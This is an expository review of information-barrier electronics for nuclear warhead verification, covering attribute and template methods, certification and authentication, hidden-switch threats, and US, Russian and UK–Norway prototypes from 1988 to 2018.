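# Minimal, inspectable electronics for verification equipment trusted by both sides

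## Why two distrustful parties cannot easily share a measuring device

An information barrier is a measuring device that takes in secret data, processes it internally and shows only the type of result that two parties agreed on beforehand, usually pass or fail. Government laboratories, first in the United States and later in Russia, the United Kingdom and China, have worked on such devices since the late 1980s. Their main purpose is to let foreign inspectors confirm that a closed container holds a nuclear warhead without learning the warhead's design.

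Treaties have so far mostly avoided the need for a shared measuring device. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, explain that American and Russian agreements limited only deployed weapons and tallied them by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers, each of which counted as an agreed number of warheads. A treaty that limited every warhead, including those in storage, would require inspectors to examine individual objects, and the state that owned them would have a motive to present fakes and keep the real weapons.

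Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector that counts the rays in each energy interval produces a gamma spectrum, which depends on the object's isotopic composition, mass and geometry (Kütt and Glaser, 2019, *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*). The spectrum can therefore distinguish a warhead from a fake, but no weapon state will reveal it because an expert could use it to infer details of the design.

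The host is the party whose secret item is measured, and the inspector is the party that must believe the result (work on monitoring AI computers calls them prover and verifier). *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) defines the barrier between them as a suite of hardware, software and procedures that separates the classified data collection from an unclassified display. The definition needs to include procedures because even the best electronics cannot stop an inspector from bringing in an uncontrolled detector, such as an ordinary film badge that records a worker's radiation dose.

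### Attributes and templates

Designers have two ways of turning a spectrum into a pass or a fail. One is the attribute method, which checks whether the item has agreed properties. The device computes a secret quantity, such as the mass of plutonium, and shows only whether it is above or below a public threshold, such as 2 kg. The device needs no secret reference data, and the inspector can test it on an unclassified sample. But the method cannot distinguish between types of warhead, and plutonium that had never been made into a weapon would still pass a test for mass and isotopic ratio if it had the right values.

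The template method compares the item's spectrum with that of a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. The comparison can be very short. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, reduce a spectrum to twelve numbers, the counts in twelve broad energy bands, and compute

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the measured count in band i and Tᵢ the template's count. The item passes if χ² stays below an agreed threshold. With a threshold of 30, random variation in the counts alone would make the device reject a genuine item about once in a thousand measurements. Real warheads of one type also differ a little in age and manufacture, so the parties would have to negotiate the figure.

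Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit the inspection of many items of one type and resist cheating better than attributes do. However, using a template requires establishing that the reference item, known as the golden warhead, is real, perhaps by letting the inspector pick one at random from deployed missiles. The template is also secret, and it must be kept unaltered and unread from one inspection to the next.

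### Certification and authentication

Either method leaves the inspector looking at a green light. The host and the inspector have different questions about that light, and the field has a name for the answer to each. Certification is the process by which the host satisfies itself that the device cannot leak its secrets. Authentication is the process by which the inspector satisfies itself that the device measures honestly. (The second term has nothing to do with passwords here.)

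If the host builds the device, it could wire the green light to come on whenever a certain condition holds. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, call such a covert feature a "hidden switch". They explain that functional testing will not expose it, because such testing finds poor design and malfunctions, while a hidden switch stays dormant until it is triggered. The device could measure a hundred known samples correctly and still give a false result on the next one.

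If the inspector builds the device instead, the host has to worry about a hidden memory or transmitter. Whiteson and MacArthur (1999), in *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, sort the ways information can leave the device into three groups: the connection that carries the permitted result, every other connection or operation that crosses the barrier (such as a power cable or a maintenance visit), and energy that the device radiates as sound, light or radio waves.

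The host cannot let the inspector take the device apart after use, because the parts may still hold traces of what they measured. MacArthur and colleagues described this change in 1998 as "irreversible". Once a simple system has measured classified material, its detector, processor and analyser all become classified and stay so after the warhead has gone. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) therefore adopts the working assumption that no component that has recorded classified information will ever leave the host country or reach the inspector's analysts. Examining the device before use is also a problem, because each side wants to be the last to have it alone. If the inspector goes first, the host can tamper with it during certification, and if the host goes first, the inspector can plant something in it during authentication.

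Whiteson and MacArthur called the two goals "generally competing and mutually exclusive". Thirteen years later MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, listed design principles for each side and found the two lists nearly identical. Both sides want a modular, simple, fully documented device, and neither will accept a "black box" from the other. The later paper is more convincing on design. The remaining dispute is over custody, because even a good design cannot settle who handles the device last.

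When the host's need to protect warhead design information conflicts with the inspector's need for confidence, the host usually wins. *Information barriers* (2001), a paper by the present and former chairs of the US working group on the subject, states the American position that protecting the information takes priority. Kouzes and Fuller likewise expected that the host would supply the equipment for sensitive items. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron see two checks on the host's advantage, since the host of one visit is the inspector of the next and either party can veto a design. This reciprocity helps when both parties have nuclear weapons, but much less when the inspector has no warheads of its own.

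The United States and Russia agreed on rules for inspection equipment under New START, the treaty that limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads, but the rules covered only a crude measurement. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) summarise them in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*. An inspecting side that brought its own equipment sent it, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with the inspector present, and stored it between uses. The equipment was a simple neutron counter, used mainly to confirm that certain objects were *not* nuclear. Authenticating it involved little more than checking that it responded to a test source. For measurements on warheads themselves, Vavrek and colleagues write, authentication "remains an open problem in arms control". Glaser and colleagues know of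 one occasion on which the United States certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors in the room, but the visitors had no way to authenticate the barrier.

### The trusted computing base

Computer security researchers had already faced half of this problem. Rushby's *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (1984) discusses single-application machines that must keep secrets from some of their own users and programs. Rushby took the idea of a trusted computing base from the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria. A trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, even if everything outside the set misbehaves.

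Rushby argues for keeping the set small because people can fully analyse a design and its implementation only when they are limited in size. That analysis has to supply the main evidence, since failed attempts to break into a system prove little. Such tests can reveal flaws but cannot show that there are none. Small, simple and localised mechanisms are easier to get right and, he adds, easier to show to be right. Adversaries need the second advantage, because a host's own knowledge that its device works as claimed does not help the inspector.

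One of his illustrations shows how little it takes to leak a secret. In an imaginary office, clerks cleared for secret work may fetch unclassified folders but may not carry anything into the unclassified vault. The vault holds 26 folders of different sizes, and a filing clerk inside hands them out and remembers who asked for what. A secret-level clerk makes six trips and asks for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest. Read as letters of the alphabet, the requests spell ENIGMA, so a secret word has reached the filing clerk, who has no clearance. Every request was legitimate, but the rules had overlooked the filing clerk's memory.

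Rushby's machines had one owner, but a warhead checker has two interested parties with different claims, and so in effect two trusted computing bases. The host's claim is that nothing secret gets out, and Whiteson and MacArthur note that an element matters less to this claim if it sits where it could not release anything. A sealed and shielded box with one narrow exit can therefore hold quite complicated electronics without undermining the host's claim. The inspector's trusted computing base, by contrast, covers the whole device, because a false pass can originate in the detector, the circuit that digitises its pulses, the analysis program, the stored template or the lamp.

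### What "simple" can mean

Nearly every project in this field has claimed to be simple, but simplicity can refer to several different quantities. One is the number of transistors or logic gates. The MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, has about 4,200 transistors, whereas a current processor has billions. White (2001), in *Increasing Inspectability of Hardware and Software for Arms Control and Nonproliferation Regimes*, made a less drastic version of the same argument, preferring an Intel 80386 to a Pentium 4. Another quantity is the amount of software. White recommended eCos, an open-source operating system that a developer can strip down to four kilobytes.

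Interfaces are a third obstacle to sharing a device. Whiteson and MacArthur advise designers to minimise barrier crossings, because each one could let information out or a covert command in. Even if a crossing is there only to pass error messages, somebody has to show that it carries nothing else. Stored state is also a risk, and MacArthur, Hauck and Thron ask that a device hold no sensitive information once it is switched off.

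Reducing one of these quantities does not always reduce the others. A template device can use a cheaper detector than many attribute devices need, but it has to store a secret. White's other proposal, a processor called LEON with an openly available design, puts memory control, timers and serial ports on the same chip as the processor. The board then has very few parts to inspect, but one of them contains about 35,000 gates. Anyone who claims that a device is simple should specify which quantity its designer reduced.

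Publishing a device's design does not show the inspector that the unit on the table matches it. White described a "perfect" system in which both countries hold the source of everything: programs, circuit diagrams, the gate layouts of the chips, and the compilers and design tools that produced them. He thought it probably unattainable but worth approaching. Kouzes and Fuller insist that reading source code creates no assurance until somebody proves that the installed program was produced from that source. The inspector can rebuild the program with the same tools and compare the two, given a trustworthy way to read out what the device contains. Vavrek and colleagues show that even a matching fingerprint of the source file can mislead, because a changed setting elsewhere in the system can make unaltered code load a different library. Hardware is harder to check. Photographs can match a circuit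 board to its drawing, but they don't show what is inside the chip packages, and the inspector cannot cut open a chip that the host is about to use on a warhead.

### Random selection

If the inspector is not allowed to examine the unit used for the measurement, it can examine a supposedly identical copy. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes the procedure. The host presents several copies, and the inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and one or more others to take home, where its specialists can examine them with whatever time and tools they want. The copies taken home are never used on a warhead, so they hold no secrets, and the host keeps control of the measuring unit throughout. Kouzes and Fuller thought this was perhaps the most powerful authentication tool.

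A worked illustration, with invented numbers, gives an idea of its strength. The host supplies ten units and secretly alters m of them. The inspector picks one to use and another to dismantle, and dismantling always exposes an alteration. Cheating succeeds unseen if the unit in use is altered and the dismantled one is sound, which happens with probability

(m/10) · ((10 − m)/9).

The host does best by altering five units (m = 5), which succeeds about 28% of the time. It gets caught 50% of the time, and in the remaining 22% both chosen units are sound. If the inspector dismantles three units, the host does best by altering two, with a success rate of about 13% and a 53% chance of exposure. Dismantling more than three reduces the host's success rate only slightly. A host that alters a single unit still succeeds whenever the inspector picks that unit for use, which happens one time in ten however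 many of the others are dismantled, and only a larger batch lowers that figure.

The arithmetic holds only if the choice is random and nobody swaps the chosen units. Hauck and colleagues consulted an organisational psychologist and the research on stage magic, and doubt both conditions. A magician can swap an object while the audience is distracted, and a fire alarm or medical emergency in the host's building could provide the same distraction. A magician can also steer a choice that feels free. Time pressure and a conveniently placed unit push people towards predictable picks, and they invent reasons for them afterwards. Choosing by dice would prevent this steering. Hauck and colleagues suggest guarding against swaps by putting each unit into a tamper-indicating container as soon as the inspector selects it. The measuring unit is still the harder one to watch because it stays in a building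 that the host controls.

The other assumption, that dismantling always exposes an alteration, matters even more. If dismantling never exposes one, the host can alter all ten units and succeed every time. If the inspector's laboratory opens only one unit and has a 50% chance of finding an alteration when there is one, altering all ten still works half the time, and altering fewer works no better. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues argued that a module's small size matters more than its simplicity, because the inspector can carry a small module home and reverse-engineer it at leisure. That holds only if the laboratory can finish reverse-engineering it, which is plausible for a chip with a few thousand transistors. For a chip with billions, none of these papers gives the chance of finding a deliberate change to a handful of them.

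## Laboratory prototypes from 1988 to 2010

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began work on one of the first information barriers in the late 1980s. The project was first proposed as radiography, which would have imaged the contents of sealed containers. It soon switched to gamma spectroscopy because the US Department of Energy thought a spectrometer would be useful to more arms control projects. The device was called CIVET, for Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes its hardware and reports the opinions of a Russian team that was studying it, led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics (VNIIA).

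### CIVET, a computer without an operating system

CIVET used a high-purity germanium detector, which distinguishes gamma rays of similar energies. Commercial modules amplified and digitized the detector's pulses. Brookhaven developed the next stage, a single custom circuit board laid out so that its components and connections were visible. The processor was an Intel 80186 EB, a 16-bit chip whose specification was available for inspection down to the pattern of metal wiring on the silicon.

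Four removable cards held all the memory in the system. The first contained the program, and the second, supplied by the inspector, contained check data for it. The third was reserved for the host's secret template. The fourth was working memory, which lost its contents when the power went off. At start-up the board read the program one 16-bit word at a time, computed a check value of up to 8 bits for each word and compared it with the value on the inspector's card. If the two differed, the word never reached the processor and the machine stopped.

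The check would catch accidental errors more reliably than deliberate changes. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit words but only 256 8-bit check values, so on average 256 words share each value. A host that knew the checking algorithm could replace an instruction with another that passed the check. Vanier and colleagues also wanted both parties to compile the program separately and compare the results byte by byte, which would expose such a substitution on any card they compared.

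Brookhaven also left out the operating system and the BIOS, the built-in program that starts an ordinary PC. The keypad was a set of passive switches that could not interrupt the processor, and the program read them only when it was waiting for a menu choice. The display still needed a controller chip, for which Vanier and colleagues recommended random selection and destructive testing of a sample.

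The Russian team praised CIVET's simple hardware, detailed documentation and lack of an operating system. Its main complaint about the software was that the reviewers had no description of the code Brookhaven had not written. That code was the commercial compilers used for the C and Fortran measurement program, and a purchased library that imitated the functions of DOS, the standard PC operating system of the time.

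The team also listed ways to attack a spectrometer of this kind. A memory chip could be disguised as a capacitor and kept running by a hidden battery, which is easiest to find by measuring the voltage in the circuits with the power off. Altered software could report a false result when it detects a radioactive label placed in or on the inspected object. This last attack is hard to block because the trigger arrives through the detector, which has to admit radiation for the device to work.

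Kütt and Glaser classify CIVET as an attribute device, but it could also compare templates, as its third memory card indicates.

### Six attributes and five computers

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied how the agency might monitor plutonium from weapons while its form was still secret. American laboratories built a prototype for this study, called the Trilateral Initiative, and showed it at Los Alamos in June 1999. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, records that the prototype tested three attributes and that nobody certified or authenticated it. One of the prototype's two analysers was a desktop computer running Windows.

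A more ambitious device followed a year later, the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier, or AMS/IB. It had two germanium detectors and a neutron counter large enough to hold a 30-gallon drum, and it tested six attributes in about an hour:

- plutonium is present;
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material;
- the mass of plutonium exceeds 500 grams;
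- the plutonium was chemically separated before an agreed date;
- the plutonium is not in the form of oxide;
- the neutron emission is symmetrical about an axis to within 15%.

The device needed both its neutron and gamma-ray detectors for the mass test. Plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons in small bursts. Counting the neutrons that arrive together gives an estimate of the plutonium-240 mass, and the gamma-ray measurement gives the isotopic ratio needed to convert that estimate into the total plutonium mass.

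Four computers acquired the data, and a fifth, called the computational block, combined their results and compared them with the thresholds. The computers were small Intel-based machines running versions of DOS. Each loaded its software from a read-only memory about the size of a floppy disk, and each analyser handled only the data for its own measurements. The fifth computer sent its yes-or-no answers to the display through a data barrier, a simple circuit that let signals travel only in that direction.

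The AMS/IB had two modes. In open mode the inspector could see the raw data from an unclassified sample, and in closed mode only the attribute lights. A separate circuit called the security watchdog monitored switches on the shielded enclosures. If someone opened a door that should have been shut, the watchdog cut the power, which erased the measurements from memory. The watchdog carried no data, so it could affect the result only by shutting the system down.

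### The demonstration of August 2000

MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues (1999), in *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier*, wrote that the project aimed to show a Russian delegation that the device could measure a classified component without revealing its secrets, and to convince the delegation that an inspecting party could fully authenticate such a device.

The delegation saw the measurement at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the device released no classified information and confirmed that a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, had the declared weapons-grade characteristics. The operators had first measured two unclassified samples in open mode. One was an asymmetrical array of plutonium plates with a high plutonium-240 content, and the other was 1.5 kg of plutonium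 oxide. Each should fail at least one of the six tests, so these measurements could rule out a display that always showed a pass.

The device had an open mode for tests and a closed mode for secret objects, so a rigged device could use the mode setting to produce false results only when they would be useful. The operators partly addressed this by remeasuring one unclassified sample, the oxide, which the Russians chose, in closed mode. This would have exposed a device rigged to give false results whenever it was in closed mode, but not one rigged to do so only when it detected some feature of the pit itself.

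White calls the demonstration very successful, and there is good evidence of this for the first objective, since a certified device measured a real component in front of foreign visitors. For the second objective, the American team documented the device "as if" the Russians were going to authenticate it, but the Russians did not do so. Williams, Frame and colleagues (2005), in *Advances in Information Barrier Design*, concede that the demonstration made "only superficial attempts" to give the inspector confidence. They worked at Los Alamos, which helped build the device, and one of them was MacArthur, which gives their admission some credibility.

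### Commercial parts behind a small barrier

Los Alamos changed its approach for the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System (NG-AMS), built between 2005 and 2008. Williams and colleagues argue that if the most complicated parts of a device are ordinary commercial products, both parties will probably already know them. An inspector would then have less reason to examine every circuit diagram and line of code. A manufacturer selling to thousands of customers is also less likely than the host to have planted a hidden switch, and the parties can buy units anonymously and choose among them at random.

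The result had one germanium detector, one neutron counter and a single data computer running Microsoft Windows XP Embedded. Commercial programs analysed the gamma rays and neutrons, and a custom script operated them by simulating keyboard and mouse input. The system started from a CD-ROM holding about 400 megabytes, nearly 300 times the capacity of a floppy disk.

The barrier was far smaller. An Intel 8051-type microcontroller, an 8-bit chip running at 12 MHz, replaced the general-purpose computer used as the AMS/IB's computational block. The microcontroller received messages from the data computer and set the output lights according to those messages and the control switches. Williams and colleagues expected that someone familiar with the 8051 could read the source code and quickly work out what it did.

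This arrangement suits the host better than the inspector, because the host's secrets could leave only through the small chip. If the Windows computer wrongly reports that the plutonium mass is above the threshold, even a microcontroller that works correctly will light the green lamp. White also notes drawbacks of using commercial products, since general-purpose ones contain functions the task does not need and manufacturers rarely publish their designs.

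The team did find a way to remove one component, the clock. A device needs the date to calculate the age of plutonium, but a battery-powered clock would keep running when everything else was off. NG-AMS instead carried two weak gamma-ray sources, one long-lived and one short-lived. The short-lived source fades faster, so the ratio between them shows how much time has passed. The team also calculated an 82.5% probability that the system would work for ten years without a replacement part, but this figure covers only accidental failure, not sabotage.

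The Russian-built AVNG was closer to the earlier American devices. American and Russian specialists jointly designed this attribute system, which tested for the presence, isotopic ratio and mass of plutonium. It ran eCos, the operating system White had recommended in 2001. Its builders demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009, after the Russian side had certified it for use there. White says it had many features to help authentication, but does not report that an inspecting party completed an authentication.

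### TRIS and the separation of red from black

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico started with a simpler measurement. Since 1994 the Pantex plant in Texas had used a Sandia instrument to confirm the identity of stored pits by comparing their spectra with templates. In 1997 Sandia demonstrated a version that displayed only an unclassified result, but it ran on a laptop, which is difficult to inspect. The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), developed in 2000 and 2001, used the same method inside a purpose-built information barrier. Its central computer was an updated version of a "trusted processor" that Sandia had completed in 1999 for an attribute device called TRADS.

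*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a system in which gamma rays strike a sodium-iodide crystal five centimetres across. This type of detector blurs nearby energies together, but the template method can tolerate that. A commercial analyser sorts the detector's pulses into a spectrum. Sandia replaced the analyser's backup battery with a resistor so that it would lose the spectrum when switched off. The spectrum then goes to the trusted processor, a welded stainless-steel can containing two separate computers.

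The "red" computer handles everything classified. It calibrates the energies using two known peaks from thorium in welding rods, groups the spectrum into broad energy bands, subtracts the background and compares the result with the template:

χ²ᵣ = (1/ν) Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ².

As before, Mᵢ and Tᵢ are the measured and template values. σᵢ is the combined uncertainty in band i, and ν is the number of degrees of freedom, which is close to the number of bands. The item passes if χ²ᵣ is below 4, so the spectrum may differ from the template by a root-mean-square average of up to two standard deviations per band.

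Seager and colleagues say TRIS uses 17 bands, while Glaser and colleagues say 16. A table in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) may explain the difference. It divides the spectrum into 17 intervals but merges two of them, leaving 16 groups. The comparison ignores two of these groups, one because it is too sensitive to calibration errors and the other because it contains a uranium-237 line that varies between plutonium samples. The remaining groups have separate tolerances. The group around the main uranium-235 line may vary by 1%, while the group containing americium-241 may vary by 20% because the amount of americium differs between plutonium items.

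The "black" computer handles the keypad and the four-line display. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates it from the red computer and blocks radio signals. The two computers communicate by light through pinholes in the plate, and in normal operation they can exchange only whole numbers. The black computer sends a number that selects a function, the red computer replies with a second number, and the black computer displays the fixed message stored under that second number. The red computer therefore has no ordinary way to send a spectrum to the screen, and a single fault in either computer should not release classified data.

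Seager and colleagues list three exceptions to the whole-number rule, all of which occur before the red computer has read anything classified. One lets the two sides pass the values needed to check the red computer's firmware, and the other two carry public cryptographic keys across the plate, one in each direction. They do not list the random numbers that the parties supply for making the keys, although these enter on the black side and the red computer uses them. Anyone certifying the interface would need to know how these numbers cross the plate.

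The permitted numbers can still leak a secret. A rigged red computer could encode it in the choice between two legitimate error messages, or in a delay of a few seconds before replying, just as the clerk in Rushby's example spelled out a word with ordinary requests. The separation makes such a leak slow and conspicuous, and gives the host a small set of messages to check. It protects the inspector much less, because the red computer alone determines whether the item matches. The black computer could also be rigged to display "match" whatever number it received, so the inspector needs to be able to trust both computers.

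### How the inspector was meant to check TRIS

The host would supply the equipment, so Sandia added ways for the inspector to examine it without opening the can. The inspector types in a key it chooses, and each computer combines that key with its firmware to calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. This hash must match the one from an identical processor whose firmware the inspector already trusts. Because the key is new each time, the host cannot store the right answer in advance.

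The check covers the start-up code, the operating system and the measurement programs, but it runs on the machine under suspicion. Altered firmware could keep a copy of the original and calculate the hash from that copy. To rule this out, the inspector has to know how much memory the computer has and that no other chip can hold the copy. The inspector also can't learn anything about the wiring inside the processor from a correct hash.

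TRIS protects its templates with a digital signature. The host and the inspector each provide a random number, and the red computer uses both to generate a private signing key. The red computer signs the template and loses the key when the power goes off. The host can keep the template but, if the device works as described, cannot later forge a signature on a different one. This protection assumes that the red computer used the inspector's number. If it secretly used only the host's, the host could calculate the private key and sign any template.

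A scanner checked the steel can for tampering by inducing small electric currents in the metal and measuring the response. This revealed holes that had been drilled and then plugged or welded shut. The random crystal structure of the welds also identified the individual can. The scan took about 10 minutes and could show that nobody had broken into the can since an earlier scan, but not that the contents were genuine at the time of that earlier scan.

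In *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010) acknowledge two further gaps. The spectrum analyser sat outside the protected can, and one of the programmable chips inside it held configuration data that the firmware check did not cover. This data defines the chip's circuit, so altering it changes the hardware.

Their successor design, NG-TRIS, moved the analyser and its power supply into the can. Reading back the configuration of the programmable chip was one of the hardest parts of the project. The manufacturer's software could do this, but it was proprietary and would itself have needed authentication, so Sandia wrote its own routine. The routine requests the data in blocks of 304 bits and has to allow for a layout that changes from one address to the next. By 2010 the prototype could record a spectrum from a test source in the laboratory,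 but its high-voltage boards had a suspected defect and Sandia was remaking them. The team also tested faster ways to check the can. A flash of heat followed by thermal imaging revealed all but the smallest repaired hole within seconds.

Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) report in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* that Sandia kept the division into red and black in the third generation of the system.

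### A Russian weapons laboratory designs its own processor

VNIITF, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, evaluated Sandia's trusted processor and then began designing its own. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) sets out the requirements. The work was partly joint, since Keith Tolk of Sandia, who had helped develop TRIS, was a co-author of the paper. The paper does not list the evaluation's findings, but its design rules indicate where VNIITF disagreed with Sandia.

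The clearest disagreement was over circuit boards. TRIS used PC-104 cards, a commercial format for small stackable computers. Seager told a workshop in April 2007 that these simple cards "facilitate inspection". Three months later Kryukov and colleagues concluded that a trusted processor could not use them. The cards have several layers of wiring, so an inspector needs X-rays to trace the inner ones. The main chips have their contacts underneath, and the cards depend on an operating system. VNIITF wanted boards with only two layers, so that all the wiring would be visible from the outside.

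The laboratory applied the same rule to software. It rejected operating systems and high-level languages in favour of assembly language, in which each written instruction corresponds to one processor command, so an inspector can compare the source with the installed program without having to account for a compiler. Sandia had welded its can shut, which protects a device that has already passed inspection. VNIITF preferred a housing that comes apart so that the inspector can see and test the modules, but this leaves more joints to shield and seal.

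The design had separate modules for calculation, communication with the detectors, the controls and display, and intrusion detection. If the intrusion module detected an opened cover or a suspicious signal during a secret measurement, it would reset the processor, erase its memory and disconnect the measuring equipment. VNIITF also dealt with the timing leak that a red–black division does not prevent. The time needed to process a spectrum could reveal information about the isotopic composition, so the device would always wait for a fixed interval before showing its result.

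Kryukov and colleagues warned that even complete documentation does not reveal what a manufacturer put on a chip. In the worst case, every component could contribute to a "shadow processor" that monitors the real one and corrects its output. They recommended buying ordinary components from different makers on the open market, but did not think this was enough. Their solution was to assume that hidden switches might exist and to surround the electronics with shielding and signal detectors to prevent anyone from activating them.

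VNIITF's approach makes a hidden switch harder to operate, but the equipment must still be checked for one. Shielding can block a radio command but not the radioactive label that the VNIIA team had described six years earlier, which the detector would pass to the processor as part of the measurement. A switch could also respond to the number of previous measurements, which requires no outside signal.

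The choice of processor was also a compromise. VNIITF required at least 100 million floating-point calculations per second, mainly to locate and analyse peaks in the gamma spectrum. Kryukov and colleagues thought programmable logic was best for transparency, but expected development to take a long time. They preferred a digital signal processor, a chip specialised for numerical work, to a general-purpose processor because it needs fewer supporting chips. In their slides for the same 2007 conference, they call the signal processor preferable without qualification.

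### Comparing the parts lists

Kütt and Glaser conclude that, with a few exceptions, these projects did not achieve the simplicity they aimed for. They wrote this while introducing a rival device, but the parts lists largely support their conclusion.

| Device | Detectors | Main processing hardware | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET, about 1990 | Germanium | One 80186 and programmable logic | None |
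| AMS/IB, 2000 | Two germanium, one neutron counter | Five small Intel-based computers | DOS |
| TRIS, 2001 | Sodium iodide | Two 586-class computers and a commercial analyser | DOS |
| NG-AMS, 2005–2008 | Germanium, neutron counter | One PC-type computer and an 8051 barrier | Windows XP Embedded; custom code on the 8051 |
| VNIITF design, 2007 | Sodium iodide, germanium, neutron counter | Signal processor or programmable logic | None |
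| NG-TRIS, 2010 | Sodium iodide | 586-class processor boards and programmable logic | DOS |

CIVET, the oldest device, is arguably the simplest of those that laboratories built, even with its undocumented library. TRIS needed only a cheap detector and a short calculation, but its can held twelve circuit boards, six for each computer, and half of the twelve were commercial products. NG-AMS had the simplest barrier but by far the most software behind it. The VNIITF design had strict requirements for boards and code, but it specified a processor much faster than TRIS would have needed to compare 16 numbers.

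## Open designs from the UK–Norway Initiative to the Red Pitaya prototype, 2007 to 2018

American and Russian laboratories designed every device in that table, and both countries had warheads to protect. In 2005 the United Kingdom offered to work with other states on verifying the dismantlement of warheads. Slides by the UK-Norway Initiative (2012) date the UK's first contact with Norway to 2006 and the start of joint research to 2007. Hoibraten (2011), presenting the project, called it the first collaboration in this field between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The partners began with what they considered the easiest task, verifying the dismantlement of a single warhead.

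The British participants came from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds the country's warheads. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) lists the Institute for Energy Technology, the Defence Research Establishment and the Radiation Protection Authority among the Norwegian participants. One part of the project dealt with "managed access", the procedures for letting inspectors into secret sites. In the other part, the two countries designed an information barrier together.

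The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other states acquire nuclear weapons and forbids Norway to seek such help, so the partners kept all information about warhead design out of the project. The circuit diagrams and programs for their device therefore contained no secrets, and the partners could publish both.

### From cobalt to plutonium

The first prototype only had to confirm the presence of cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope with two strong, well-separated gamma peaks. This was enough at the time because, according to slides from the UK-Norway Initiative, the partners were preparing an exercise in Norway in which a cobalt source stood in for the fissile material in a mock-up weapon. In the Norwegian exercises of 2008 and 2009 they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host called Torland and British participants playing the inspectors. The cobalt device let them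 practise an inspection without handling plutonium, but it did not test whether simple electronics could analyse a plutonium spectrum.

The second prototype took on that problem. It checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, as it would be in weapons-grade material. The area A of an isotope's peak in the gamma spectrum is proportional to the number N of its atoms. In the standard calculation,

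N₂₃₉ / N₂₄₀ = (A₂₃₉ / A₂₄₀) · (λ₂₄₀ b₂₄₀ ε₂₄₀) / (λ₂₃₉ b₂₃₉ ε₂₃₉),

where λ is the isotope's decay rate, b the share of decays that emit the chosen gamma ray, and ε the share of those rays that the detector records. Physicists have tabulated λ and b, and the two values of ε nearly cancel if the peaks are close together in energy. The areas are harder to obtain, because the software has to separate each peak from its neighbours and from the background underneath. If it subtracts too much from the plutonium-240 peak, the sample will look closer to weapons grade than it is.

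Kütt and Glaser describe a set of custom modules built from commercial parts. An ATmega2560, an 8-bit microcontroller running at 16 MHz, processed the data. The American NG-AMS had also used an 8-bit chip, but only to pass on results from a Windows computer. The UK–Norway chip did the analysis itself, so the inspector had far less software to examine. The unit was light and battery-powered, and its gamma detector was attached externally.

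The UK–Norway device was simpler partly because it tested fewer attributes than the AMS/IB, which had tested six, including mass. It checked only for plutonium with the right isotopic ratio, so a small piece of weapons-grade plutonium could pass in place of a whole warhead.

In autumn 2012 the team took the device to Dounreay, a licensed nuclear site in Scotland, and measured plutonium samples of several hundred grams each while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, watched. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new version on internationally recognised plutonium standards. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the device can confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. They used the tests to estimate rates of false passes and false failures, but their working paper does not give the figures. They saw interpreting the results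 as the remaining difficulty, since an inspector facing a closed container cannot compare each result with a known composition, as the team did at Dounreay.

The team also wrote the software twice, once in Ada, a high-level language, and once in assembly language, which VNIITF had preferred because it needs no compiler. Both versions perform the same calculation, and the team wanted to find out which would be easier to authenticate. The mathematics is easier to read in the Ada version. A reviewer can also feed the same spectra to both versions and investigate any disagreement.

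Such a comparison would not expose a weakness in a calculation that both versions use. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, applied the published algorithm to plutonium data the Initiative had collected during development. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the algorithm fitted peaks, and they judged that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also studied how other radioactive sources could distort the result.

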